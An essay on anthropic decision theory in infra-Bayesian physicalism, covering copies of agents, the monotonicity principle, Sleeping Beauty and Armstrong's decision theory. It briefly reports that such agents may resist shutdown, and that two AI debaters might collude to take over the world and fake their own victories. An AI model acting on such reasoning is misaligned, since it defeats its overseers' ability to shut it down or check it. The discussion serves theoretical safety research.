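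This answers the charge that the boundary is arbitrary, provided one can accept fractional minds, but it doesn't show that a decision theory has to respect the boundary. IBP also uses counterfactuals to determine what is running, but different ones. Bostrom considers what would happen to one half of the wire if something interfered with the other. The bridge transform uses counterfactuals in which the program returns something else, which changes both halves together. Unreliable components can also reduce the total variation distance, so IBP has a quantity that varies by degrees too. But that distance concerns the probability that the program runs, and it can't exceed 1, whereas two of Bostrom's 0.85 minds add up to 1.7.

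### Weighting an observer by its address

Under another view, UDASSA, thickness itself can matter. The name combines the universal distribution, a prior that favours whatever short computer programs can produce, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai originated the idea in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. Roughly, you consider the programs that would print out your experiences, and give more weight to the shorter ones. Such a program would probably describe a universe and then give directions for finding you in it. Each extra bit in the directions halves the weight, so two people with identical experiences can have different weights. Suppose the shortest directions were a room number in binary. The number 1 takes one digit and the number 10 takes four (1010), so you would be eight times as likely to be the copy in room 1.

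*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* discusses a computer printed on a flat sheet and stuck face to face with its mirror image to make one thicker computer. The two are then peeled apart. The essay describes it as reasonable that the two thin computers together have double the experience of a single one, and notes that a good betting strategy can count each thin computer separately. That strategy is right if you add the copies' winnings together, but whether to add them is part of what the two sides dispute.

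If two thin computers do count double, the doubling has to happen somewhere. Paul Christiano used a similar case to argue for UDASSA. A computer two atoms thick has two equally short sets of directions to the simulation running on it, one for each layer. After the split there are still two, so nothing changes at that moment. The thick computer already counted double. Assuming that the layers conduct to each other while they are joined, the three views compare as follows:

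| | One thin computer | Two joined into a thick one | The same two, peeled apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| UDASSA | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| IBP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

UDASSA makes the transition smooth, but it has other problems. If you were a simulation and cared about your own weight, you should apparently pay to move to a computer with thicker wires, although you could never notice the difference. This conclusion also assumes that the directions for locating you go layer by layer. If the shortest directions picked an entry from a list of computers instead, the thick computer would count once, and nobody has a practical way to find the shortest directions. UDASSA can, however, handle a world with infinitely many copies, because most of them are so hard to locate that their combined weight stays finite.

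Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, also finds that this type of approach has counterintuitive consequences. In an ending added in 2015, he recommends that you think of yourself as all your copies at once and compare theories about the world by their ordinary prior probabilities. This is close to ADT, and as in IBP, you don't need to ask which copy you are. Tomasik thinks the number of copies still matters in practice, because more copies can do more good together.

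The number of identical copies can often matter in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Suppose a thousand servers run the same program on the same history, and each sends medicine to a different patient. Although the runs are identical, the patients are different people, and a loss function may take account of every one of them. A thousand runs can therefore achieve more than a single run, as long as their effects are not also repetitions of each other.

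### A thousand people in pain

A thousand people in pain seem worse than one, and this is the hardest case for a theory that ignores repetition. Ordinary people have different memories and bodies, so different programs represent them, and a loss function can add up over those programs. The problem arises when a thousand isolated servers all run the same minute of the same person's agony. Bostrom would count a thousand pains, but an IBP agent would see no value in switching off 999 of the servers.

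In the original theory, the agent would give up nothing to switch off the last copy either, because the monotonicity principle doesn't let it prefer that a program not run. The objection therefore applies better to the non-monotonic version, in which the agent can have that preference. The number of copies still doesn't matter in that version, because adding an exact duplicate only renames the physical states.

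Kosoy's remarks to Filan suggest a reply. A loss function can refer to a program that represents a whole society, including its people and their interactions. The size of the population is then part of what that program computes, and it doesn't depend on how many times the program runs. An agent with such a loss function could regard a village of a thousand sufferers as much worse than a village of one, even if the villagers were exactly alike. Somebody would still have to specify what counts as a person inside the program, so the question about thick wires could return as a question about what the agent values. Whoever writes the loss function would then have to answer it, but it wouldn't need an answer in the theory of what the universe runs.

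The reply doesn't cover the isolated servers. A program that simulates a thousand identical people who never interact outputs the same thing as the program for one of them, repeated a thousand times. Under Proposition 2.15 of the 2021 post, the agent can leave out any program whose output it can work out from another's, and fill it in at the end. So if the agent knows about the repetition, a world that runs the one-person program also counts as running the thousand-person program. One server and a thousand servers therefore have the same loss, whatever the loss function. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this case. The society program can make the number matter only if its people affect one another or differ in some way. Anyone who is sure that a thousand isolated copies of the same agony are worse than one has to reject the premise that value depends only on which computations the universe runs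 and what they output.

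## What does a selfish agent want for copies whose lives differ?

If a thousand servers run the same minute of the same life, an IBP agent has only one history to care about. If two copies have seen different things, there are two histories, and a selfish agent needs some way to weigh one life against the other. In their 2021 post *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel have the agent judge the situation by the better life. Part of this answer follows from the bridge transform, and they chose the rest.

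### Where copies come apart

Suppose the agent walks down a corridor and opens the door at the end, and the universe runs the agent's program both on finding a red room there and on finding a green one. The set of experienced histories then contains a separate history for each copy, but the corridor appears only once. The set is like a tree whose trunk is the shared past and whose tips are the points where the copies' lives end.

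Copies can diverge only by observing different things, because a computational universe gives each program a single output, so two copies with the same history take the same action. If two machines run the same history and one breaks down on day four while the other continues to day ten, the tree contains all ten days and has no tip at day four, so the agent's loss does not count the breakdown as a death.

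### The best-off copy sets the loss

A conventional selfish agent has a loss function L that assigns a number to every destiny, which is a history that reaches the time horizon. Definition 3.1 in the post turns L into the physicalised loss:

L_phys(y, α) = min over ha in X of [ max over destinies d that continue ha of L(d) ].

Here y is the computational universe and α is the set of computational universes that physics does not rule out. Together they determine X, the set of experienced histories. The notation ha means a history h followed by an action a. The formula assigns each experienced history the loss of the worst way it could have continued to the horizon, and the agent's loss is the smallest of these values. A copy that reaches the horizon has nothing left to live through, so its value is the loss of its life. With one copy that lives to the horizon, the agent's loss is the same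 as in the conventional theory.

For example, suppose that a full life lasts ten days and the loss is the fraction of those days that are bad. The red copy has two bad days followed by eight good ones, for a loss of 0.2. The green copy has nine bad days out of ten, for a loss of 0.9. If the red copy stops early, the formula counts each of its unlived days as bad:

| The red copy's last day | Red copy's score | Green copy's score | The agent's loss |
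|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Day 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Day 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the agent doesn't care what happens to the green copy as long as the red copy stays better off. It would give up nothing to save the green copy's life or to turn six of that copy's bad days into good ones. But it would let the green copy suffer a tenth bad day to spare the red copy one of its two bad days.

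This rule applies to copies that exist together, but the agent still averages over outcomes that exclude each other. If a fair coin sends a single agent to one room or the other, the agent's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If the universe contains both copies, the loss is 0.2, just as if the agent were certain to get the red room. The agent would therefore rather have a copy in each room than toss a coin to pick one room, even if the coin were heavily biased towards red.

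Kosoy and Appel conclude that the best-off copy determines the loss, that death is always the worst outcome, and that creating more copies must always be beneficial. The last claim is slightly too strong, because an extra copy that is worse off than the best-off one doesn't change the loss. Death is the worst outcome in the sense that it is the worst way for a given life to continue. A short life can still be better than a long one, as in the second row, where the red copy dies on day four but is better off than the green copy. Kosoy and Appel add that this attitude to death makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept shutdown.

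### What the bridge transform forces

The conclusions about death and extra copies would hold even if Kosoy and Appel had not used a minimum. They follow from the monotonicity principle, which requires that the loss never increases when more programs run. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. The universe may run the agent in neither room, in one of them, or in both. The principle requires that

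L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both), and

L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

Never running is therefore the worst case, and adding a second copy to either room can't make things worse. The inequalities don't determine how "red only" compares with "green only", so the agent may prefer either one.

These inequalities rule out averaging. Suppose the agent assigns a loss of 0.55, the average of the two lives, to a universe with both copies, and 0.2 to a universe with only the red copy. This breaks the second inequality in the first line. One can still write down such a loss function, but it would not have the intended effect. Under the original bridge transform, the worst case for "red only" includes a green copy somewhere, so the agent expects a loss of 0.55 whether or not anyone builds that copy, and it has no reason to stop anyone from building it. Proposition 3.1 in the post shows more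 generally that the worst-case expected loss under a bridge transform stays the same if you raise the loss of each situation to the highest found there or in any situation where physics encodes more about the programs.

The same thing happens to an agent that would rather die than live badly. If it assigns a loss of 0.5 to "neither" and 0.9 to "green only", the worst case for "neither" includes the green copy, so the agent treats the two outcomes as equally bad.

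Kosoy has since pointed out that two agents that obey the principle can never be pure rivals. If their losses were exact opposites, any extra program that helped one would hurt the other, which the principle forbids, so neither agent could care what happens. This is a problem for AI safety proposals like debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Kosoy expects selfish physicalist debaters to cooperate instead, take over the world, and run each debater's program on the input "I won the debate". Each debater would then have a copy that won, and each cares only about its best-off copy.

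### Is physicalism to blame?

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity*, an essay from April 2023, argues that the trouble comes from infra-Bayesian reasoning in general. In its example, an agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, so it supposes that countless copies of this person are already suffering there in exactly the same way, but that no copy of the child is enjoying the ice cream. If the badness of repeated torture grows more slowly than the number of repetitions, one more victim makes things almost no worse, and the agent chooses the torture.

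In IBP, exact repetitions add nothing at all, but the argument also works under a much weaker assumption. For example, if the badness grew with the square root of the number of victims, and the agent assumed there were already a trillion victims, one more would add only about half a millionth of the badness of a single case. An ordinary Bayesian agent might also believe the universe is full of unseen copies, but it would have no reason to expect more torture than ice cream among them, so it would refuse.

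A reply to the essay, apparently by Kosoy, accepts only part of this. An infra-Bayesian agent reaches the conclusion only if its Knightian uncertainty allows for anything at all being simulated somewhere. IBP makes that assumption because of how hypotheses should behave when the agent describes the world in finer detail. The reply conjectures that this behaviour is important for learning, but concedes that nobody knows whether it is necessary. So the essay is right that the problem can arise without physicalism, but pessimism alone isn't enough to produce it.

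### Adding the lives up

Kosoy and Appel call Definition 3.1 "somewhat arbitrary" but say the monotonicity principle is not. When a reader asked whether the loss could be a total, Kosoy said a sum over programs would also be allowed. She and Appel used a minimum because it seemed less extreme.

The sum works if it adds up benefits rather than losses. Adding the two losses gives 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so the green copy would make things worse, which the principle forbids. Instead, the agent gets one point for each good day that any copy lives through and nothing for a bad day, and its loss is minus the total. The red copy contributes eight points and the green copy one. The loss is −9 with both copies and −8 with the red copy alone, so even the green copy's miserable life is a small improvement.

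The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent could raise the green copy's good days from one to seven by lowering the red copy's from eight to five. Under the minimum, the agent's loss would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, so it refuses. Under the sum, the total would rise from nine good days to twelve, so it accepts. Under the sum, the agent would also prefer nine copies with one good day each to a single copy with eight, provided that the nine had all diverged, since identical runs still count only once. This preference for many poor lives over one good one may be what Kosoy meant by "extreme".

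Under either rule, minimum or sum, a selfish agent has no reason to avoid creating a miserable copy, because it can't value a day of agony below a day that never happens. The choice of rule does determine what the copies would do for each other.

### The doubts of Kosoy and Appel

Kosoy and Appel did not think this matched human preferences. People can imagine worlds that would be better off not existing, and Kosoy admitted to a reader that she didn't know how the framework could model someone who holds that view. The post offers four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

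- Perfect physicalists do obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- Nobody can be sure what follows death, so an agent with an open mind will give some probability to an afterlife, and will rank death above the absolute worst case.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its odd consequences.

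The suggestion about afterlives reinterprets a preference for death over torture as a belief, specifically a prior that is biased against believing in death. This might fit some people, but it misdescribes someone who expects nothing after death and prefers death to torture for that reason.

Accepting the consequences may be less dangerous than it sounds. Kosoy and Appel consider an AI that adopts a human user's preferences and then applies the principle to them. For an unselfish agent like this, the destruction of everything it values takes the place of death, and the best-off version of the world takes the place of the best-off copy. They expect the AI to choose badly in two situations. The first is a choice between total destruction and something even worse, but they argue that something must already have gone terribly wrong by then. The second is when the AI creates several disconnected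 worlds, one good and others bad, which it would usually have no motive to do. They give an exception in which an AI has to satisfy two users, Alice and Bob, and builds a separate world for each. Alice's world might contain things that Bob finds atrocious, but the AI would overlook them because Bob's own world is going well.

They also warn that they may have missed other failures. About a year later, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

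### Loss functions without the restriction

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, removes the restriction with its conservative bridge transform. The 2021 post had mentioned essentially the same idea as a "cheap way" to escape monotonicity, but Kosoy and Appel expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy, who devised the mathematics of the new transform, describes it as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must.

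An agent can now be certain that there is no green copy, and so it can have a reason not to create one. With the same two full lives as before, these are some of the rules it could use:

| How the agent scores its copies | Neither | Red only | Green only | Both | Allowed in the 2021 theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Minus the number of good days | 0 | −8 | −1 | −9 | Yes |
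| Average | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | No |
| Average, with non-existence at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | No |
| Worst-off copy | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |

Under the last three rules, adding a green copy to a universe that has only a red one makes things worse. Under the fourth, the agent would also rather not exist than live only the green life. A footnote in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the change as a move from agents that care only about their best-off copy to agents with many kinds of loss function. This description fits the agents the 2021 post considered, but the principle always allowed the sum.

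The later theory does not recommend any of these rules, but it does restrict how a hypothesis can link the copies. Suppose a green copy will exist if and only if the agent would press a button in the red room. By Proposition 4 of *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, physics must then encode whether the agent presses it. If pressing and not pressing are the only options, the universe has to run the agent in the red room, so the red copy must exist even if the agent doesn't press the button.

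An agent that dislikes having miserable copies may create one by working out exactly what it would do in the green room, because this means running its own program on that input. The wrong of simulating a suffering mind is usually called "mindcrime". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* warns that fear of mindcrime could interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent might have to stop worrying about whatever it simulates on one trusted computer.

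Kosoy thinks part of the old principle still holds as a fact about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't. Even an agent that scores itself by its worst-off copy could only assume, not confidently learn, that no green copy exists.

### Which copy will I be?

The first response on Kosoy and Appel's list is that humans are not perfect physicalists. They suggest that we may need a theory of conventional agents that live in a physicalist universe. Such an agent would add to its physics a "theory of epiphenomena", which predicts which of several copies "I" will experience. They do not provide one. The reply to the 2023 essay mentions a related idea, "transcartesian agents", as another way to explain or avoid the monotonicity principle.

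It is easy to see what such a theory would add in the case of the corridor. A physicalist hypothesis is complete once it predicts that the program runs in both rooms. A conventional agent with its hand on the door still wants to know which colour it is about to see. If it expects red with probability q, its expected loss is

0.2 × q + 0.9 × (1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.7q.

When q is 1/2, this value is 0.55, the average that the original theory ruled out. The existence of the green copy lowers the value by 0.7 × (1 − q) compared with being certain of the red room. This explains why a person might dread being copied into a bad life even if another copy has a good one.

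The theory would have to supply q. SSA and SIA both give 1/2 if there is one copy in each room. If a thousand identical machines run the green copy and only one runs the red, someone who counts machines will set q at 1/1001. IBP doesn't count repeated identical runs, so it can't set q this way. The later version lets an agent include any q in its loss function as a weight on the red copy's life, but doesn't determine which q to use. Two agents with weights of 1/2 and 1/10 could agree about every physical fact and every program's output, but still disagree about whether to open the door.

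## What does the theory say about Sleeping Beauty?

Whether the agent should open the corridor door depended on how much weight to give each copy, which IBP leaves to the loss function. The best-known puzzle about such weights is Sleeping Beauty, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced to philosophers. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands, then give her a drug that makes her forget the day. If the coin landed heads, they let her sleep until the experiment is over, but if it landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but she can't tell one waking from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

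### A half or a third?

Elga argues that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. Suppose the researchers then tell her that it is Monday. They wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it that afternoon, and she should now give heads a probability of 1/2. So before she knew the day, "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" must have been equally likely. If they tell her instead that the coin landed tails, she has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" must also have been equally likely. All three cases are therefore equally likely, and the coin lands heads in only one of them.

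David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty gave heads probability 1/2 and knew that she would wake at least once. Now she has woken, as she expected, and has learned nothing about the coin. But when she hears that it is Monday, her confidence in heads rises to 2/3, because she had split the 1/2 for tails equally between Monday and Tuesday, and the odds of heads against tails are now 1/2 to 1/4. If nobody has tossed the coin yet, she is two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads. Lewis accepted this, but Barlow notes that nearly all later writers have found it unsatisfactory. Elga's answer is also odd, because Beauty can foresee on Sunday that her confidence in heads will drop from 1/2 to 1/3 on Monday, although she won't have learned anything new about the coin by then.

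Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3, and SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class consists of Beauty's wakings. Double halfers think the probability should be 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Bostrom (2007) rejects both usual answers in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* and proposes a double-halfer hybrid model, which he admits appears to violate Bayes' rule.

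Barlow puts these positions into one framework by describing Beauty's situation as a pair, the result of the toss and the day. Let a be her probability for heads and Monday, and b her probability for tails and Monday. That leaves 1 − a − b for tails and Tuesday. The principles that clashed in the white rooms become three equations:

- Given tails, the two days are equally likely: a + 2b = 1.
- On Monday, Beauty should agree about the coin with an outsider who also knows that it is Monday: a = b.
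- The coin is fair: a = 1/2.

Any two of these equations determine a and b, and each pair gives a different answer. Thirders reject the equation for the fair coin and get 1/3 for every case. Lewis rejects agreement with the outsider. A double halfer who rejects the equal chances for the two days gets a = b = 1/2, so Tuesday has probability 0 and Beauty is certain on waking that it is Monday. At least one philosopher has accepted this. Most double halfers want Tuesday to remain possible, so they redefine conditional probability, and Barlow finds that their redefinitions have undesirable mathematical properties.

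Barlow analyses an example by the philosopher John Pittard that is awkward for halfers. Four people, A, B, C and D, go to sleep, and the researchers choose one of them at random to be the "Waker". Three times in the night they wake the Waker and one of the others, a different one each time. The two can talk before they go back to sleep and forget the awakening. Suppose A wakes and finds B awake too. One of them must be the Waker, and the situation is symmetrical, so it seems that each should give herself a probability of 1/2 of being the Waker.

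A halfer can't say this, because A was sure to wake at some point whoever the Waker was, so on waking she still gives herself a 1/4 chance of being the Waker. If she is the Waker, there is a 1/3 chance that this is her meeting with B, so the joint probability is 1/12. B also has a 1/4 chance of being the Waker, and in that case A was bound to meet B, so the joint probability is 1/4. A should therefore be 1/4 confident that she is the Waker and 3/4 confident that B is, while B believes the reverse. They will still disagree however long they discuss it. Pittard himself remained a halfer.

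### Can bets settle it?

Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay x for a ticket worth 1 if the coin landed tails, and that she cares about her total winnings. On Sunday, she can work out that always buying would lose x on heads and gain 2(1 − x) on tails. The expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should plan to buy at any price below 2/3. This is exactly a thirder's confidence in tails, which looks like a victory for thirders. A halfer can reach the same price, however, if she thinks of each choice as covering two tickets.

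This depends on her decision theory. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice brings about, which is the purchase of one ticket. Evidential decision theory also considers what the choice is evidence for. On tails, Beauty's other waking will make the same choice, so buying one ticket means that she buys two. Her highest price is then:

| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder (SIA) | 2/3 | 4/5 |
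| Halfer (SSA) | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Armstrong (2017) observes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that a causal decision theorist using SIA generally makes the same choices as an evidential decision theorist using SSA. You therefore can't infer someone's probabilities from her choices unless you know her decision theory.

The other two combinations lose money. At a price of 0.75, the evidential thirder buys, because she expects to gain (2/3) × 2 × 0.25 − (1/3) × 0.75, or about 0.08. Over the whole experiment she loses 0.75 on heads and gains 0.5 on tails. If on Sunday she had also bet 0.625 on heads at even money, which she would then have considered fair, she would lose 0.125 whichever way the coin landed. The causal halfer, by contrast, would sell tickets at 0.6, and would lose 0.1 for certain if on Sunday she had also bet 0.7 on tails at even money.

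Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Hitchcock in 2004 and Briggs in 2010 used Dutch book arguments to support thirder reasoning. Armstrong objects that these arguments depend on an unstated assumption about how much Beauty, at each waking, cares about what happens to her at the others. Beauty loses money over all her wakings combined, but if the Beauty who wakes on Monday doesn't care what happens to the Beauty who wakes on Tuesday, she might not mind the combined loss.

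According to *Anthropics*, a forum comment about these pairings, SSA reliably gives the choices that Beauty would have planned on Sunday only if she combines it with an evidential type of decision theory and uses the smallest possible reference class, which contains only exact copies of her in her present state. No standard decision theory always gives those choices if the class is larger. With the smallest class, every world that contains at least one such copy keeps its full prior weight, however many copies it contains.

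Long-run frequencies don't settle the matter either, because halfers count weeks and thirders count wakings. If the researchers repeat the experiment every week, the coin will land heads in half the weeks, but only a third of the wakings will happen in those weeks.

### Armstrong's decision theory

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. ADT does without it and uses only what halfers and thirders agree about: the chance of each result of the toss, what Beauty values, and the fact that her copies are identical. He derives her bets from three principles:

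- An agent can commit her future self to a decision, unless her future self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. Beauty can commit both wakings on Sunday, but on Monday she can't commit Tuesday's waking.
- How a problem came about doesn't matter, as long as the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.
- If two situations have the same setup, the same possible combinations of choices, and the same payoffs to each agent, the agents should choose the same way in both.

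The principle about commitment is enough for an unselfish Beauty in the original story. The principle about origins covers a version in which nobody exists on Sunday and the coin decides whether a machine creates one Beauty or two. Under this principle, the created Beauties should choose as if an earlier Beauty had planned for them. Only selfish agents need the principle about payoffs, because an earlier Beauty can't commit copies to a plan when each wants the money for herself. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could object to the principle about payoffs, since it treats the copies' choices as linked.

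What Beauty should pay then depends on what she values:

| What Beauty values | Expected gain from buying | Buys below |
|---|---|---|
| A cause that receives all the money | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| The total welfare of all her copies | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself, defined physically | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |
| Herself, defined psychologically | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

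To explain the two kinds of selfishness, Armstrong calls the two possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. They differ only in name. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely. If it lands tails, both exist. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about the woman with her own name, so if only Snow White exists and loses x, Sleeping Beauty loses nothing. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty identifies with whoever exists on heads, because that person has her mind, but on tails she still cares only about herself. Armstrong thinks the difficulty of choosing between these definitions shows that selfishness is not a stable concept.

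If Beauty cares about the average welfare of a population that also includes Ω other people, each gain or loss affects the average less. By Armstrong's formula, the most she would pay is then 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which is 1/2 with nobody else, 4/7 with one other person, and almost 2/3 with a large population. He compares this with SSA, where the answer depends on the choice of reference class, but it is less surprising that your decisions depend on whom you care about.

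Armstrong uses self-confirming linkings to extend the theory to agents who aren't identical. A linking restricts which combinations of choices two agents could make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For identical agents, "we will choose the same way" is self-confirming, but "we will choose opposite ways" is not, because two identical agents who believed it would still choose the same way. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary chances of the coin.

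For example, suppose that at each waking Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour, in which case she values the ticket at five pence more than its face value of £1. If the price is below two-thirds of a pound, or more than five pence above that, she can safely assume that she will make the same choice at every waking. Between those prices she can't, because the assumption would lead her to buy at wakings when she likes the colour and refuse at the others.

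Armstrong claims only that ADT makes certain gains possible, not that it is the ideal decision theory. If different agents could agree to link their decisions in several ways, they also need a fair way to divide the gains, a problem he leaves aside. If utilities are bounded, ADT still works with infinitely many observers, where both SIA and SSA break down.

### Two wakings, one history

An IBP agent, like an ADT agent, chooses one policy in advance for every run of its program. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 post doesn't discuss Sleeping Beauty. The results below follow from its definitions, but Kosoy and Appel haven't claimed them. Assume that Beauty is an IBP agent who knows about the fair coin and the researchers' plan.

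Suppose that the wakings are identical, that each ends with Beauty seeing what her own ticket earned, and that she cares about nothing later. On tails, the universe runs her program on the same inputs on Monday and Tuesday: her memories of Sunday, a plain room, and finally a gain of 1 − x. These are two days but only one history, so the set of experienced histories contains it once. Her expected gain from buying is

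½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

and she buys if x is below 1/2. A thousand wakings on tails would make no difference, whereas Armstrong's Beauty who values total welfare would then pay up to 1000/1001. In IBP, Beauty also doesn't need a principle that links the choices of identical copies, since two runs on one history can't differ.

Beauty pays up to 1/2 for a ticket whether or not she knows that it is Monday, as a double halfer would. Suppose the researchers tell her the day when she wakes, and sell tickets only on Monday. Her program runs on "it is Monday" whichever way the coin lands, so the expected gain is again ½ − x. Barlow's equations show that no ordinary probability distribution gives 1/2 in both cases and also treats the two tails days as equally likely. The IBP agent doesn't face this problem, because she has no probability for which waking she is in, and so never has to revise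 one.

Now suppose that Beauty sees nothing about her winnings until Wednesday, when the researchers wake her for good and show her the total balance, which is all she cares about. On heads it is −x, and on tails it is 2(1 − x), so the expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

and she buys if x is below 2/3. The wakings are as identical as before, but the purchases now add up to something that she sees. The forgotten wakings don't count against her, even if their histories end when the drug takes effect, because the Beauty who reads the balance on Wednesday is the best-off copy.

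This is the same formula as for Armstrong's Beauty who gives all her money to a cause. IBP can represent her too, just as it can represent the identical servers that sent medicine to different patients. In ADT, Beauty's values determine whether identical copies count once or twice, but IBP counts them once, so the number of purchases can matter to her only through the effects the purchases have elsewhere.

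### What does Beauty learn when she wakes?

Barlow's discussion of conditional probability suggests an objection. When Beauty plans for a given history, IBP weights each result of the coin toss by the probability that the universe runs her program on that history at all. A thirder would say Beauty knows something more specific, namely that this very waking is happening. If you know a specific fact, you shouldn't condition on a weaker one that follows from it. Barlow calls this mistake using an improper conditioning event.

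He finds it in a model by the physicists Hartle and Srednicki. A universe goes through many cycles, each either red or blue, and each cycle has some chance of containing observers. On one theory every cycle is red, and on another only some are. The two theories are equally likely before anyone makes an observation. Suppose there are a thousand cycles, only one of them is red on the second theory, and each is almost certain to contain observers. You see red. Hartle and Srednicki's calculation still gives the second theory a probability of about 1/2, because somebody was almost certain to see red on either theory. Barlow calculates 1/1001, which is also the answer that both halfers and thirders get in this example.

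If all the observers are the same program with the same memories, IBP gives the result that Barlow rejects. The universe is almost certain to run the program on "red" under either theory, so seeing red barely changes how much each theory influences the agent's choice. One could defend IBP by arguing that if the runs are identical, "this waking" adds nothing to "a waking with this history", so there is no more specific fact to condition on. Armstrong points to the same ambiguity when he says that it is hard to separate what I expect to see from what someone exactly like me will see. The drawback is that an agent who sees red learns almost nothing from it, even though red is a thousand times rarer on one theory than on the other.

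The two approaches agree if no two runs can share a history. In Pittard's example, A meets B at most once, so her program runs on "woken with B" once if A or B is the Waker, and never otherwise. IBP gives equal weight to A being the Waker and B being the Waker, as thirders do.

### A red room and a green room

The same thing happens if the researchers paint the rooms. On tails, Beauty wakes in a red room on one day and a green room on the other, in random order. On heads, her only room is red or green with equal probability. The two tails wakings are now different histories, so for a selfish Beauty the loss function has to combine them. With Kosoy and Appel's physicalised loss, the better-off copy determines the result. At a price of 0.6, with each waking ending when she sees what her own ticket earned, two of her policies compare as follows:

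| Outcome | Probability | Gain if she buys in both colours | Gain if she buys only in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, red room | 1/4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Heads, green room | 1/4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Tails, one room of each colour | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected gain | | −0.1 | 0.05 |

On tails, only one copy needs to win, so if the copy in the red room has bought a ticket, a second ticket in the green room adds nothing. On heads, the ticket in the green room is a loss. Beauty should therefore buy a ticket in one colour of room and refuse in the other. Either colour works, as long as she chooses it in advance.

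At a ticket price of x, the expected gain is ½ − x from buying in both red and green rooms and ½ − 3x/4 from buying only in red ones. Buying only in red rooms is therefore better than buying in both at any price above zero, and better than not buying at all if x is below 2/3. If she has chosen red, she will pay 0.6 for a ticket in a red room but refuse to pay 0.01 for the same ticket in a green one.

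No degree of belief in tails can explain this. Red and green are equally good evidence about the coin, so if her bets expressed her credence, she would have to be about two-thirds confident of tails in one room and not confident at all in the other. Her bets depend on what her other copy will already have won. She uses the wall colour much as she might use a second coin. This lets her avoid buying a losing ticket in half the cases where the coin lands heads, while ensuring that one of her copies wins on tails.

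The formula ½ − 3x/4 also applies to Armstrong's physically selfish Beauty. She ignores the loss on heads if it falls on Snow White, while the IBP agent avoids that loss by not buying in the green room. At 0.6, both of Armstrong's women buy because each cares only about herself. The IBP agent chooses one policy for both rooms and needs only one winner, so it buys in only one.

### Is the best-off rule to blame?

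If it seems absurd to refuse an almost free ticket because the wall is green, the simplest response is to blame the loss function and replace it with the sum, which the theory also allows. For the sum to satisfy the monotonicity principle, each waking needs a fixed value larger than x, so that even a waking with a losing ticket is worth something. This doesn't affect Beauty's choice, because the number of different wakings is the same whatever she buys. Leaving out the fixed value, the rules compare like this at a price of 0.6:

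| How Beauty combines different wakings | Buys in both colours | Buys only in red | Best choice at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | −0.1 | 0.05 | One colour only |
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.05 | Both colours |
| Average | −0.1 | −0.05 | Neither |
| Worst-off copy | −0.1 | −0.15 | Neither |

With either the sum or the average, she treats the colours alike, buying in both if x is below 2/3 for the sum or 1/2 for the average. So once the wakings differ, these rules give the same prices as Armstrong's total and average. The average and the worst-off copy need the non-monotonic theory, but the sum alone shows that the strange behaviour in the green room comes from one loss function and that IBP doesn't require it.

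The sum also fits the pairing that *Anthropics* recommends. A red waking is certain on tails and has a probability of 1/2 on heads, so SSA with the smallest reference class makes Beauty 2/3 confident of tails when she sees red. If the class includes all her wakings, her confidence stays at 1/2. She then refuses to pay 0.6 in either room, as long as her choice in a red room tells her nothing about what she would do in a green one. On Sunday, however, she would have expected to gain 0.1 by buying in both.

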